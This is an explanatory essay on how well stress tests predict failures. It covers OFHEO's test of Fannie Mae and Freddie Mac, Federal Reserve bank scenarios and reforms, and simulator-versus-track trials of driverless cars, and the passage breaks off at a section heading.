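For mortgage losses, the law required OFHEO to find the worst regional experience on record in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Within ten years 14.9% of them had defaulted, with an average loss of 63.3% of the unpaid balance, so lenders lost about 9.4% of the money. OFHEO based its house prices on the same slump, assuming that prices across the country would move as they had from 1984 to 1993 in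 a census division made up of Texas and three of those four states.

Statistical models then converted prices and interest rates into defaults. For a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, the chance of default in a given quarter was

P(default) = exp(Xβ_D) ÷ (1 + exp(Xβ_D) + exp(Xβ_P))

X stands for facts about the loan, such as its age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owes more than the house is worth. β_D contains the weight of each fact in predicting default, and β_P contains its weight in predicting early repayment. OFHEO estimated the weights from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It gave loans for more than 90% of a house's value a default weight of 0.233, and loans for 60% or less a weight of −1.150. With everything else equal, the first group was therefore about four times as likely to default (exp(0.233 + 1.150) ≈ 4).

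The test also assumed "no new business", so it covered only mortgages that the companies already had or had committed to take on. The 1992 law required this at first and let OFHEO reconsider after four years. *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), advised against changing the assumption because OFHEO would have had to guess the type and quality of ten years of future loans and how the companies would pay for them.

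### Twenty-four passes

To many people the test looked extremely severe. Fannie Mae commissioned a paper, *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard*, to estimate how likely such conditions were. In it, Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag (2002) used historical data to generate three million possible futures. Only 65 contained a fall in interest rates as large as the one in the test, and none contained a rise as large as the test's. They reasoned that if the companies held enough capital to pass, insolvency must be less likely than the scenario. If the chance of insolvency were one in 500,000, guaranteeing $1 trillion of the companies' debt would cost the government an average of $2 million.

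This reasoning has a gap, because a company that can survive one extreme combination of events may still fail in a different one that is much more likely. Each added condition, such as interest rates that jump and then stay at the new level for nine years, makes a scenario rarer, but makes it harder to survive only if the company is vulnerable to that condition.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, up to June 2008. At the end of 2006, Fannie Mae had $16.1 billion more than it needed and Freddie Mac had $21.4 billion more, according to National Mortgage News' *Proposal Could Boost GSE RBC Requirements*. But after OFHEO made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, the revised figures for 2003 showed capital almost exactly equal to the requirement.

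On September 6, 2008, the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion of public money. Frame and colleagues point out that the companies failed even though the stress scenario never occurred.

### Separating the scenario from the model

A stress test can fail because its imagined crisis is too mild, or because its equations miscalculate the crisis's effects. Frame and colleagues tried to measure each error separately. They focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. They did not have access to the companies' own loan records, so they used a commercial database that identified the two companies' loans and resembled their overall business fairly closely.

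They began by giving OFHEO's default model the true course of house prices and interest rates, so any remaining error had to come from the model. It predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, both at the end of 2007 and in 2008. The actual shares were about 2% and 2.5%, roughly four to five times as high. The model had also predicted too few defaults between 2002 and 2006, but by much smaller amounts, so its record in calm years gave little idea of how badly it would do in a crash.

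OFHEO had never re-estimated the weights. Frame and colleagues re-estimated them for each quarter, using the latest seven years of data and keeping OFHEO's equation. This alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. The weights had changed a great deal. By the end of 2008, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about 16 times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, compared with four times in the older data.

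They then added the borrower's credit score, whether the lender had documented the borrower's income and assets, local unemployment, and house prices by county instead of by large region. The expanded model predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but predicted too many defaults from 2008 on. Nearly all the improvement came from adding unemployment and county house prices. Credit scores and documentation made little difference to the forecasts, even though careless lending features heavily in popular accounts of the crash.

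The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall by 11% from their peak, but they fell by almost 18%. Oddly, prices in the test rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before they started to fall. New mortgages become riskier during their first few years, so many borrowers in the test got through much of the dangerous period while their houses were still gaining value. The test also didn't replace loans that people paid off, so the companies had less exposure when prices dropped.

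To see how much each fault mattered, Frame and colleagues ran the ten-year test with three versions of the model and two paths for house prices. They looked for the first quarter in which losses, after subtracting fee income, exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of guaranteed loans:

| Default model | Losses first exceed 0.45%, OFHEO's price path | Losses first exceed 0.45%, actual price path | Loss estimated at the time of the takeover, OFHEO's price path |
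|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | around early 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | near the end of 2007 | late 2006 | 3.7% |

With OFHEO's original model and house-price path, the warning comes in the same quarter as the government takeover. Until the start of 2008, this version projects that the companies would make money on these mortgages through ten years of housing stress, because fees would exceed losses. Re-estimating the model moves the warning three quarters earlier, and so does using actual house prices. The added variables hardly change the date of the warning on OFHEO's price path, but they more than double the estimated loss. With all the corrections together, the warning comes almost two years before the takeover.

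OFHEO could have re-estimated its model at the time, but it could not have used the actual house prices, because in 2006 most of the fall had not happened yet. Keeping the model up to date would therefore probably have produced a warning in late 2007, when house prices were already falling. Even the re-estimated model lagged behind events, because it could reflect the new pattern of defaults only after some of those defaults had occurred.

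These dates are also approximate because the reconstruction covers one type of mortgage and leaves out an adjustment that OFHEO made to align its predicted defaults with those on the benchmark loans from the 1980s. Frame and colleagues could not update that adjustment without the original data, but they doubt that leaving it out introduced much bias.

They think the mildness of the scenario explains why the companies failed despite the test, but is "not an indictment of the test itself". A regulator could always invent a crisis so severe that no company meeting the requirement would fail, but the capital needed might cost the public more than the added safety was worth. The national fall in prices had no precedent since the indexes began, and credit-rating agencies had missed the possibility too. They do think it fair to criticise the ten quarters of rising prices.

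The 11% figure seems defensible, because someone choosing a scenario in 2001 could reasonably have thought that a national repeat of the worst regional slump was bad enough. The assumption that postponed the stress for two and a half years is harder to defend, because someone could have noticed it without foreseeing 2008.

### Loans that did not exist yet

Up to about 2005, even the best version of the reconstructed test implies that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because lending standards in their data had changed only modestly by 2007.

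They trace the result to the test's assumption that the companies would take on no new business. A test run in 2005 therefore left out loans made in 2006 and 2007, which accounted for more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008. Buyers had taken out those loans near the top of the market, so they soon owed more than their houses were worth. In the fullest version of the model, run with OFHEO's own price path, the expected loss in the third quarter of 2008 was about 5.6% on loans from each of those two years, 3% on loans from 2005 and 1.4% on loans from 2004.

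In effect, the test measured whether a company could survive if it took on no new business after the day of the test. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying and guaranteeing mortgages, so by the 2008 crisis they were exposed to loans that OFHEO had not tested a few years earlier. Predicting future loans is speculative, as GAO said, but leaving them out amounted to predicting that they would add no important risk.

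The assumption also kept the estimates of required capital low for years, then made them shoot up when prices began to fall. If OFHEO had acted on a warning in 2007, the companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly, charge higher fees or guarantee fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues think the resulting shortage of credit might have made the crisis worse.

### The cost of publishing the whole model

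The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish its test in enough detail for other people to run it, and to adopt it as a formal regulation after inviting comments. OFHEO therefore printed every equation and weight and released the computer code. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". The companies needed to plan their capital, and investors needed to judge the test for themselves.

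This openness made changes slow. Before OFHEO finished the regulation, Fannie Mae and others asked it to severely limit future revisions for the sake of stability. OFHEO refused to commit to this and wrote that its continuing research would "doubtlessly" suggest re-estimating the models from time to time, but it never re-estimated them while the test was in force.

A change to the stress test could take two years. Some of the equations recorded a profit when a borrower defaulted and the company foreclosed. In June 2006, OFHEO said it planned to adjust the equations that calculated losses from defaults (Federal Register, 2006). It formally proposed the change in December 2007 and gave the public 90 days to comment (OFHEO, 2008). The correction took effect on June 25, 2008, about ten weeks before the takeover. According to the Federal Register (2008), it would have raised Fannie Mae's requirement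 at the end of 2006 from $26.9 billion to $36.6 billion, and Freddie Mac's from $15.3 billion to $20.7 billion, though both would still have passed.

Slow procedure only partly explains why the default model stayed the same. OFHEO was able to amend the regulation several times between 2002 and 2006, and its 2006 proposal was a package of technical changes that it described as "capital neutral". Frame and colleagues suspect that politics made substantial changes much harder. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies spent more than $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. The law also fixed the interest-rate paths and tied the mortgage losses to a historical benchmark, whereas the Federal Reserve now sets new scenarios for banks every year.

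Publication may have done a second kind of harm by showing the companies which risks the test overlooked. Before the test began, some commenters warned OFHEO that a company could cheaply insure itself against the two published interest-rate paths and remain exposed to others. OFHEO answered that the companies could also insure against any paths it added to the regulation, and that it would run additional scenarios as part of its ordinary supervision. In an earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), Frame, Gerardi and Willen argued that publication let the companies take on risks that the models captured poorly, such as loans to people with weak credit histories.

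There is little evidence that they did so on a large scale. In the later version, the credit scores of new borrowers fell only slightly, with the highest score among the weakest tenth going from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. The case that publication discouraged updating is stronger, although it rests on the legal requirements and the sequence of events rather than on any record of OFHEO deciding against a new estimate for that reason.

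Publishing the equations and weights of OFHEO's original model did have one clear benefit, because Frame and colleagues could not otherwise have run it with the true house prices. Outsiders would still have known that the companies passed the test and then failed, but they would have found it much harder to tell how much of the error came from the scenario and how much from the model.

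## How central banks choose crisis scenarios, and how the choices compared with later events

The Federal Reserve has more freedom than OFHEO had. Each year it writes a "severely adverse" scenario for large banks, within limits it sets for itself. Its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* calls for conditions like those of US recessions since the Second World War.

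Staff set unemployment first. It typically rose by three to five percentage points in severe post-war recessions, so the scenario uses a rise in that range, or a larger one if unemployment would otherwise peak below 10%. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, unemployment starts at 4.5%. Even a five-point rise would take it only to 9.5%, so the scenario uses a rise of 5.5 points to reach 10%.

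The floor makes the imagined recession deeper when the economy is healthy. The Federal Reserve wants this because a test that became harder during a slump would push banks to cut lending at the worst moment. Its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) also allow unemployment to rise by less than four percentage points under certain economic conditions.

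Staff then feed the unemployment path into a small model of the US economy. Okun's law, a historical link between unemployment and output, gives the fall in gross domestic product (GDP). The Phillips curve, which links high unemployment to low inflation, gives the path of prices. A Taylor rule, which describes how central banks usually respond to inflation and spare capacity, gives short-term interest rates. Staff follow written guides for most other variables, and many of these guides allow a range of values. In 2026 staff generally chose values near the upper third of each range.

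| Variable | Path in the 2026 scenario | How staff set it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027 | 10% floor |
| Real GDP | falls 4.6% | Okun's law |
| Inflation | falls from 2.8% to 1% | Phillips curve |
| Three-month government rate | falls from 3.7% to 0.1% | Taylor rule |
| Ten-year government bond yield | falls 1.8 points to 2.3% | guide, then the model |
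| House prices | fall about 30% | guide based on the ratio of prices to incomes |
| Commercial property prices | fall 39% | range of 30% to 45% |
| Share prices | fall about 58% | guide that requires larger falls after larger rises |
| Extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds | rises from 1 to 5.7 points | guide with a range |

The 2007–2009 crisis strongly influences these numbers. The ten-year yield falls by close to the 1.6 percentage points it lost between 2007 and early 2009. Output in the euro area, Britain and Japan drops about 7.5% below its expected path, as it did in that crisis. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices, and some must assume that their largest trading partner defaults.

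Peak unemployment is a poor guide to how severe a scenario is. It was 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but the Federal Reserve reports that GDP fell by 7.8% in the first and 4.6% in the second. Unemployment rose slightly less in the 2026 scenario, by 5.5 percentage points instead of 5.9. If GDP had fallen as much for each point of that rise as it did in the 2025 scenario, it would have dropped by about 7.3%, so the new economic model probably accounts for most of the difference.

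### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

The Federal Reserve's method chooses a type of crisis, a deep recession, before considering what a particular bank owns. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the bank's holdings to choose the scenario. The tester decides how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer searches everything within that limit for the scenario in which the bank loses most.

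This requires a measure of plausibility. For one variable, a natural choice is the number of standard deviations from its expected value. For several variables, Breuer and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which also takes account of how the variables usually move together. With two variables it is

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the two moves in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between them.

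Suppose that changes in unemployment have a standard deviation of two points and changes in interest rates a standard deviation of one point. Their correlation is −0.5, because rates usually fall in recessions. Bank A makes consumer loans and loses $3 billion for each point that unemployment rises. Bank B holds long-term bonds. It loses $1 billion for each point that unemployment rises and $4 billion for each point that interest rates rise, and gains $4 billion for each point that they fall. If the limit is a distance of 3, the search finds a different worst case for each bank:

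| Scenario | Distance | Bank A's loss | Bank B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment up 6 points, rates down 1.5 | 3 | $18 billion | $0 |
| Unemployment unchanged, rates up 2.6 points | 3 | $0 | $10.4 billion |

A regulator who tested both banks only against the recession would conclude that Bank B was in no danger, even though the scenario that hurts Bank B most is, by this measure, as plausible as the recession.

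*Reverse stress testing* starts with the bank's failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. If Bank B fails when it loses $7 billion, the most plausible cause is a 1.75-point rise in interest rates, at a distance of about 2. If the variables follow a normal distribution, Bank B has about a 2% chance of losing that much. Bank A might hold $21 billion and fail only at a distance of 3.5, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 4,000. Britain's financial regulator began requiring banks to run reverse stress tests in 2010. In practice, managers often ask what would make the business unworkable, which can include a loss of customers' confidence as well as losses on loans.

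Both methods depend on past correlations, but in the 1970s unemployment and interest rates sometimes rose together. If the correlation in the example were +0.5 instead of −0.5, a rise of 6 points in unemployment and 1.5 points in rates, which would cost Bank B $12 billion, would have a distance of 3 instead of 4.6. A computer search also covers only the variables included in it. If each bank faces its own worst case, regulators can't easily compare the results or add them up to see how the whole system would cope with one recession.

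### The pandemic recession of 2020

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a scenario with a severe recession, and within weeks the pandemic caused a real one.

| Variable | Scenario published in February 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | rises from 3.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2021 | reached 14.8% in April 2020, fell below 7% by the end of the year |
| Real GDP | falls 8.5% over seven quarters | fell about 9% over two quarters, then largely recovered by the end of the year |
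| House prices | fall 28% | rose about 10% during 2020 |
| Share prices | fall 50% | fell 34% by late March, recovered by August |

Unemployment rose well above the scenario's peak, but US banks lost little on their loans. In 2020 they wrote off about 0.5% of their loans, roughly the same share as in 2019, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Their profits fell by more than a third, mainly because they set money aside for defaults, most of which never happened.

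Government aid broke the usual link between losing a job and missing a loan payment. Congress sent cheques to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, let many borrowers postpone mortgage payments and gave small firms loans that they often did not have to repay. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) estimated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* that 76% of workers who qualified for regular unemployment insurance could receive more in benefits than they had earned.

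The Federal Reserve's February scenario was out of date, so in June 2020 it published calculations for three harsher ones, in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%. It projected loan losses of $560 billion to $700 billion and a fall in the large banks' combined capital ratio from 12% to between 9.5% and 7.7%. These calculations left out the stimulus payments and the extra unemployment benefits. The actual ratio rose to about 13% by the end of the year.

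The models projected losses without the main aid programmes, and nobody can rerun 2020 without them, so it would be unfair to treat the gap as a simple model error. But the unemployment rate had become a bad predictor of what would happen to banks. The low losses are also weak evidence that the banks could have survived the February scenario, because the banks never faced its two years of rising unemployment or its fall in house prices.

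### Silicon Valley Bank and rising interest rates

The opposite problem appeared in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve then raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% in February 2023. When rates rise, older bonds lose value because they pay less interest than new ones. Duration measures how sensitive a bond portfolio is to interest rates, and a portfolio with a duration of six years loses roughly 6% of its value for each one-percentage-point rise.

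By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, nearly as much as its shareholders' entire stake of about $16 billion. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. More than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on March 10, when regulators closed the bank.

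The Federal Reserve's 2015 tests included a sharp rise in interest rates, in a milder "adverse" scenario run alongside the main "severely adverse" one. In the severely adverse scenarios that followed, short-term rates fell or stayed near zero, and long-term rates generally fell too. Low rates follow almost automatically from how staff build these scenarios, because high unemployment reduces inflation and low inflation leads the central bank to cut rates. The February 2022 scenario kept short-term rates near zero even though US inflation was already above 7%.

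Silicon Valley Bank failed without ever having taken this test. The bank had grown so quickly that the Federal Reserve would first have tested it in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. It probably would have passed, because falling rates would have raised the value of many of its bonds, like those of Bank B in the example above, and the capital calculation did not include a run by depositors.

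Even a scenario with rising rates might not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's weakness. US accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their purchase cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, and Silicon Valley Bank could also leave unrealised losses on its other bonds out of its regulatory capital. It reported a capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022. A test that used the same accounting would have left out most of the fall in bond values, which becomes a recorded loss only when the bank has to sell. To predict the failure, testers would have needed to combine rising rates with bonds valued at market prices and depositors who might withdraw their money within hours.

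The Federal Reserve says its stress tests mainly cover losses on loans, trading and operations. It supervises liquidity risk (the danger of running out of cash) separately. In the 2026 results, loans account for $625 billion of the $708 billion in projected losses, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*.

The Bank of England made a different choice in September 2022, when it published a scenario in which inflation peaked at 17% and its own interest rate rose to 6%. Both were already rising fast by then, so the scenario is better evidence of a more flexible method than of foresight.

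### What happened when researchers checked many tests

Two famous cases can't show how well stress tests usually work, and researchers who have checked larger numbers of them reach different overall conclusions. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) reviewed the methods that central banks and international bodies used before and after the 2008 crisis, and concluded that the tests were "ill-suited as early warning devices". In one particularly bad case, the International Monetary Fund cited stress tests in August 2008 as a sign that Iceland's banking system was resilient, and all three of the country's large banks collapsed that October.

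Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, investigated why so few stress tests before 2008 had revealed serious weaknesses. They ran simple stress tests for a large sample of past banking crises and compared the results with actual economic growth. Unless the economy was already weak before the crisis, the great majority of scenarios based on historical data were not severe enough. The models also assumed a pattern of growth that did not fit many of the crises. Alfaro and Drehmann list other proposed explanations, including risks the testers had missed and feedback between banks and the rest of the economy.

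Borio and colleagues think the timing of a test makes these faults worse. During a boom, borrowers repay their loans, asset prices rise and measures of risk fall, so the financial system looks strongest when it is becoming most fragile. Small shocks produce small losses in the models, which usually lack the feedback that turns a moderate loss into a crisis, such as banks selling assets at the same time and driving down one another's capital.

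They are more positive about tests run during a crisis. In early 2009 the US government tested 19 large banks, projected losses of about $600 billion and told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. The "more adverse" scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Actual unemployment was 9.3% in 2009, worse than the scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, better than the scenario. The test still helped restore confidence, partly because the government had promised to provide any capital that investors would not. A test then could work well without predicting anything new, because everyone already knew there was a crisis.

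Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*. European regulators published each bank's projected losses under an ordinary "baseline" scenario and an adverse one. The researchers used the two projections to estimate how strongly each bank's losses depended on the economy. They then used these estimates to predict losses under the economic conditions that actually followed, and compared the predictions with the real losses.

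Suppose a stress test projects that a bank will lose 1% of its loans if the economy grows by 1%, and 3% if the economy shrinks by 3%. Growth is four points lower in the second case and losses are two points higher, so each lost point of growth adds half a point of losses. If the economy then shrinks by 1%, the test implies losses of 2%. Actual losses of 4% would show that the test had understated how sensitive the bank's losses were to growth, whether or not anyone had predicted the recession.

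On average, the European predictions were informative and unbiased. They also helped predict how banks' share prices responded to economic news, a useful separate check because investors had no reason to copy the regulators' models. Philippon and colleagues found no general bias in favour of banks of a particular size or ownership type. However, they found some evidence that the tests underestimated the exposures of banks in countries with already weak banking systems, where such errors do the most damage.

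The two conclusions are compatible. Philippon and colleagues used the economic conditions that actually occurred, so their result supports the way the tests estimate bank losses from economic conditions. Borio and colleagues mainly ask whether a test run in calm times would reveal that a crisis was possible, which also depends on the choice of scenario.

Stress tests that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong about individual banks. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European test in July 2010, and that November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Belgian and French bank Dexia passed comfortably in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. It relied heavily on short-term borrowing and held a lot of government debt from troubled countries, and the test did not fully cover either risk.

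In *Can Macro Variables Used in Stress Testing Forecast the Performance of Banks?* (2012), Federal Reserve economists Guerrieri and Welch compared forecasts of US banks' results with and without economic variables like those in the stress tests. The variables improved the forecasts of some measures but not others. Even the best models' forecasts were so uncertain that it was hard to distinguish the effects of different economic scenarios. A projection of a bank's capital to the nearest tenth of a percentage point is therefore far less precise than it looks.

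### Capital for crises that nobody predicted

Regulators can reasonably answer many of these comparisons by saying that a stress test does not have to predict the next crisis if it makes banks hold enough capital to survive whatever happens. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of losses whether the losses come from mortgages, a pandemic or a war. On this view, the imagined recession is used to set a large safety margin, and it matters little that the real recession has a different cause.

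A large US bank must hold common equity (the safest form of capital) equal to at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by their risk, plus a *stress capital buffer*. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the Federal Reserve's stress test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. A bank that loses nothing in the test's recession scenario still has to hold the minimum buffer, which gives it some protection against crises that the scenario leaves out.

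The experience of 2020 offers some support for stress testing. Large banks entered the pandemic with more than twice the capital ratio they had in early 2009, so they could have absorbed substantial losses. Stress tests helped raise that ratio, as did international rules requiring more capital. Because government aid prevented most of the losses, the pandemic did not show whether the banks had enough capital.

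The reply is weaker when regulators use a scenario to decide how much capital each bank needs. In the earlier example, the recession costs Bank A $18 billion and Bank B nothing. The banking system might have enough capital in total, but the extra capital would be in Bank A and would not help Bank B when interest rates rose. Banks also respond to the results. If the test treats long-term bonds as safe and consumer loans as dangerous, banks can grow more cheaply by buying bonds.

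Capital also offers less protection against a run. The Federal Reserve notes that in 2007–2009 investors lost confidence in firms whose capital ratios were still above the legal minimum. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did much the same in 2023. Enough capital to cover the hidden losses on the bank's bonds would have helped, but regulators could have required that capital only if the test had first revealed the losses.

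### More scenarios and more disclosure

Testing several different crises makes it less likely that a bank is vulnerable to a crisis that nobody tested. If the regulator in the example used both scenarios and kept the larger loss for each bank, it would find the danger to both Bank A and Bank B. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, argued for this approach in an October 2023 speech, *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*.

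The Federal Reserve had begun to experiment by then. In 2023 it applied an additional market shock with rising interest rates to the trading businesses of the largest banks. In 2024 it ran four "exploratory" tests. Two assumed that banks suddenly had to pay much more to keep their deposits, and two assumed that five large hedge funds failed at once. In the hedge-fund tests, the largest banks lost between $70 billion and $85 billion. The results did not affect any bank's capital requirement, so staff could try unusual scenarios without arguing over how much each would cost the banks, but the banks also had less reason to act on the findings.

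Since then the Federal Reserve has focused on making the main test more open and its results more stable. In December 2024 it announced that it would seek comments on major changes, citing "the evolving legal landscape". Banking groups sued it the same month for more information and a greater say. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to propose new rules, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reported. Under the proposal, it would publish its models and scenarios every year and invite comments on the scenarios, and on any important change to the models, before using them.

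The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They closely follow the proposal, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (Bao, 2026, *Fed passes stress test reform by 6 votes to 1*). From 2028, the Federal Reserve will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The existing buffers remain in place until 2027 because the Federal Reserve decided to wait for models that take public comments into account.

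Averaging makes planning easier for the bank and reduces the effect of random variation in the test, but it also delays the response when a new risk causes a real deterioration. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from three percentage points to five, the average is four, so only half of the increase counts in the first year.

Publishing the models brings back the problem that OFHEO had, since banks can look for risks that the equations miss. During earlier reviews, the Federal Reserve recorded warnings that banks could reverse-engineer the test. Banks also saw the draft 2026 scenario more than two months before the Federal Reserve took its snapshot of their finances. The Federal Reserve proposed moving the snapshot date from December 31 to September 30 to make room for public comments. If drafts continue to appear in October, the earlier date would also give banks less chance to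 rearrange their holdings after seeing them.

The Federal Reserve now says in its policy statement that it generally does not expect to issue additional scenarios. It can include particular dangers in the severely adverse scenario. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and only the more damaging one will count. The second shock broadens the test for those banks, but a regional bank with a small trading business and many long-term bonds would still face only one recession.

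Barr, still a member of the Federal Reserve's board, cast the only vote against the final rules and said they would significantly weaken the test. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. Bao reports that Appel wants supervisors to use stress tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This approach would suit unusual scenarios better, but supervisors would then need another way to decide how much capital each bank needs.

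## The same driving scenarios run in a simulator and in the real world

Engineers who test driverless cars can often stage an imagined situation with a real car on a closed track, whereas bank regulators can check a stress test only against crises that happen to occur. In a *paired trial*, engineers run the same case in a simulator and in reality and compare the pass-or-fail results. This is the most direct check on a simulator, because the driving software, the situation and the definition of failure all stay the same. If the results differ, the cause must be the simulator, a mistake in reproducing the case, or chance variation between runs. The comparison doesn't require knowing how often the situation arises on ordinary roads.

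When testers run the same scenario in a simulator and in the real world, the car can pass both tests, fail both, pass only in simulation (false confidence) or fail only in simulation (a false alarm). Testers need to count each of these outcomes separately, because a useless simulator can still agree with most real-world results. If the car fails 2% of the scenarios in the real world, a simulator that passes everything will agree with the real result 98% of the time.

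Pairing a simulated test with a real one also requires an exact description of the scenario. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a verbal description, such as a car driving fast on a straight road. A logical scenario gives a range of values, such as a speed of 10 to 20 metres per second, and a concrete scenario gives a single value, such as 15 metres per second. Testers can repeat only a concrete scenario in both the simulator and the real world, and even then the real equipment may miss the intended values.

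### A pedestrian who hesitates

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The researchers scanned the site with cameras and lidar and built a digital copy of it, down to the cracks in the road. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then continues.

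Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they pause (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so an unsafe run could be a collision or a near miss. If the pedestrian was beside the car, a run could count as unsafe even with more than a metre between them.

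Software tried 1,294 combinations in the simulator, and 2% were unsafe. They followed no simple pattern that a tester could have found by trying a few cases by hand. The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three that were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two with only safe cases around them. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. They made 23 runs:

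| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

When cases that were unsafe in simulation were run on the track, 62.5% of the runs were unsafe. For cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% of the track runs were safe. In one unsafe run, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused, and finally hit it.

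If the simulator's results were unrelated to the track results, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore had some predictive value, but 23 runs are too few to show how much. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 91% for 5 out of 8, and from 68% to 99.8% for 14 out of 15. Both intervals assume independent runs, but the eight runs in the top row came from only two cases, so the true uncertainty is larger.

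Even with the 93.3% result, the simulator could miss most real failures, because it rated nearly every case safe. If the two track results held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 cases it rated unsafe and about 85 of the 1,268 it rated safe would be unsafe on the track. The simulator would then have passed more than 80% of the real failures.

That calculation probably exaggerates the danger. The one unsafe run in the bottom row came from a case that the researchers had picked because it was close to unsafe ones, and all five runs of the two safest cases were safe. But five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and one of the five came within 30 centimetres of the limit. To bring that upper bound down to 1%, the team would need about 300 safe runs. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half-day on about 25 runs, so at that pace, 300 runs with one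 pedestrian at one intersection would take 12 days.

In the single case of false confidence, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. On the first track run, the smallest gap was 1.94 metres, a very near miss. Two more runs with the same settings gave 6.36 and 5.73 metres, close to the simulated figure. If the researchers had run this case only once, they could have reported either excellent agreement or a serious failure of the simulator. In another case, the smallest gap ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs.

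Some of this variation came from the track equipment. A person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point. To separate such errors from the simulator's own, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the settings actually achieved on the track. The simulated drives still differed substantially from the real ones. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator modeled the effect of a slight slope inaccurately. Even simulations with identical settings differed from one another, because Apollo did not always behave the same way.

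The researchers concluded that their simulator was good at finding cases worth trying on the track, but not accurate enough by itself to guarantee anything about the real car. They also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs and attributed four to planning, typically because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in the collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

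### Replacing the simulation one part at a time

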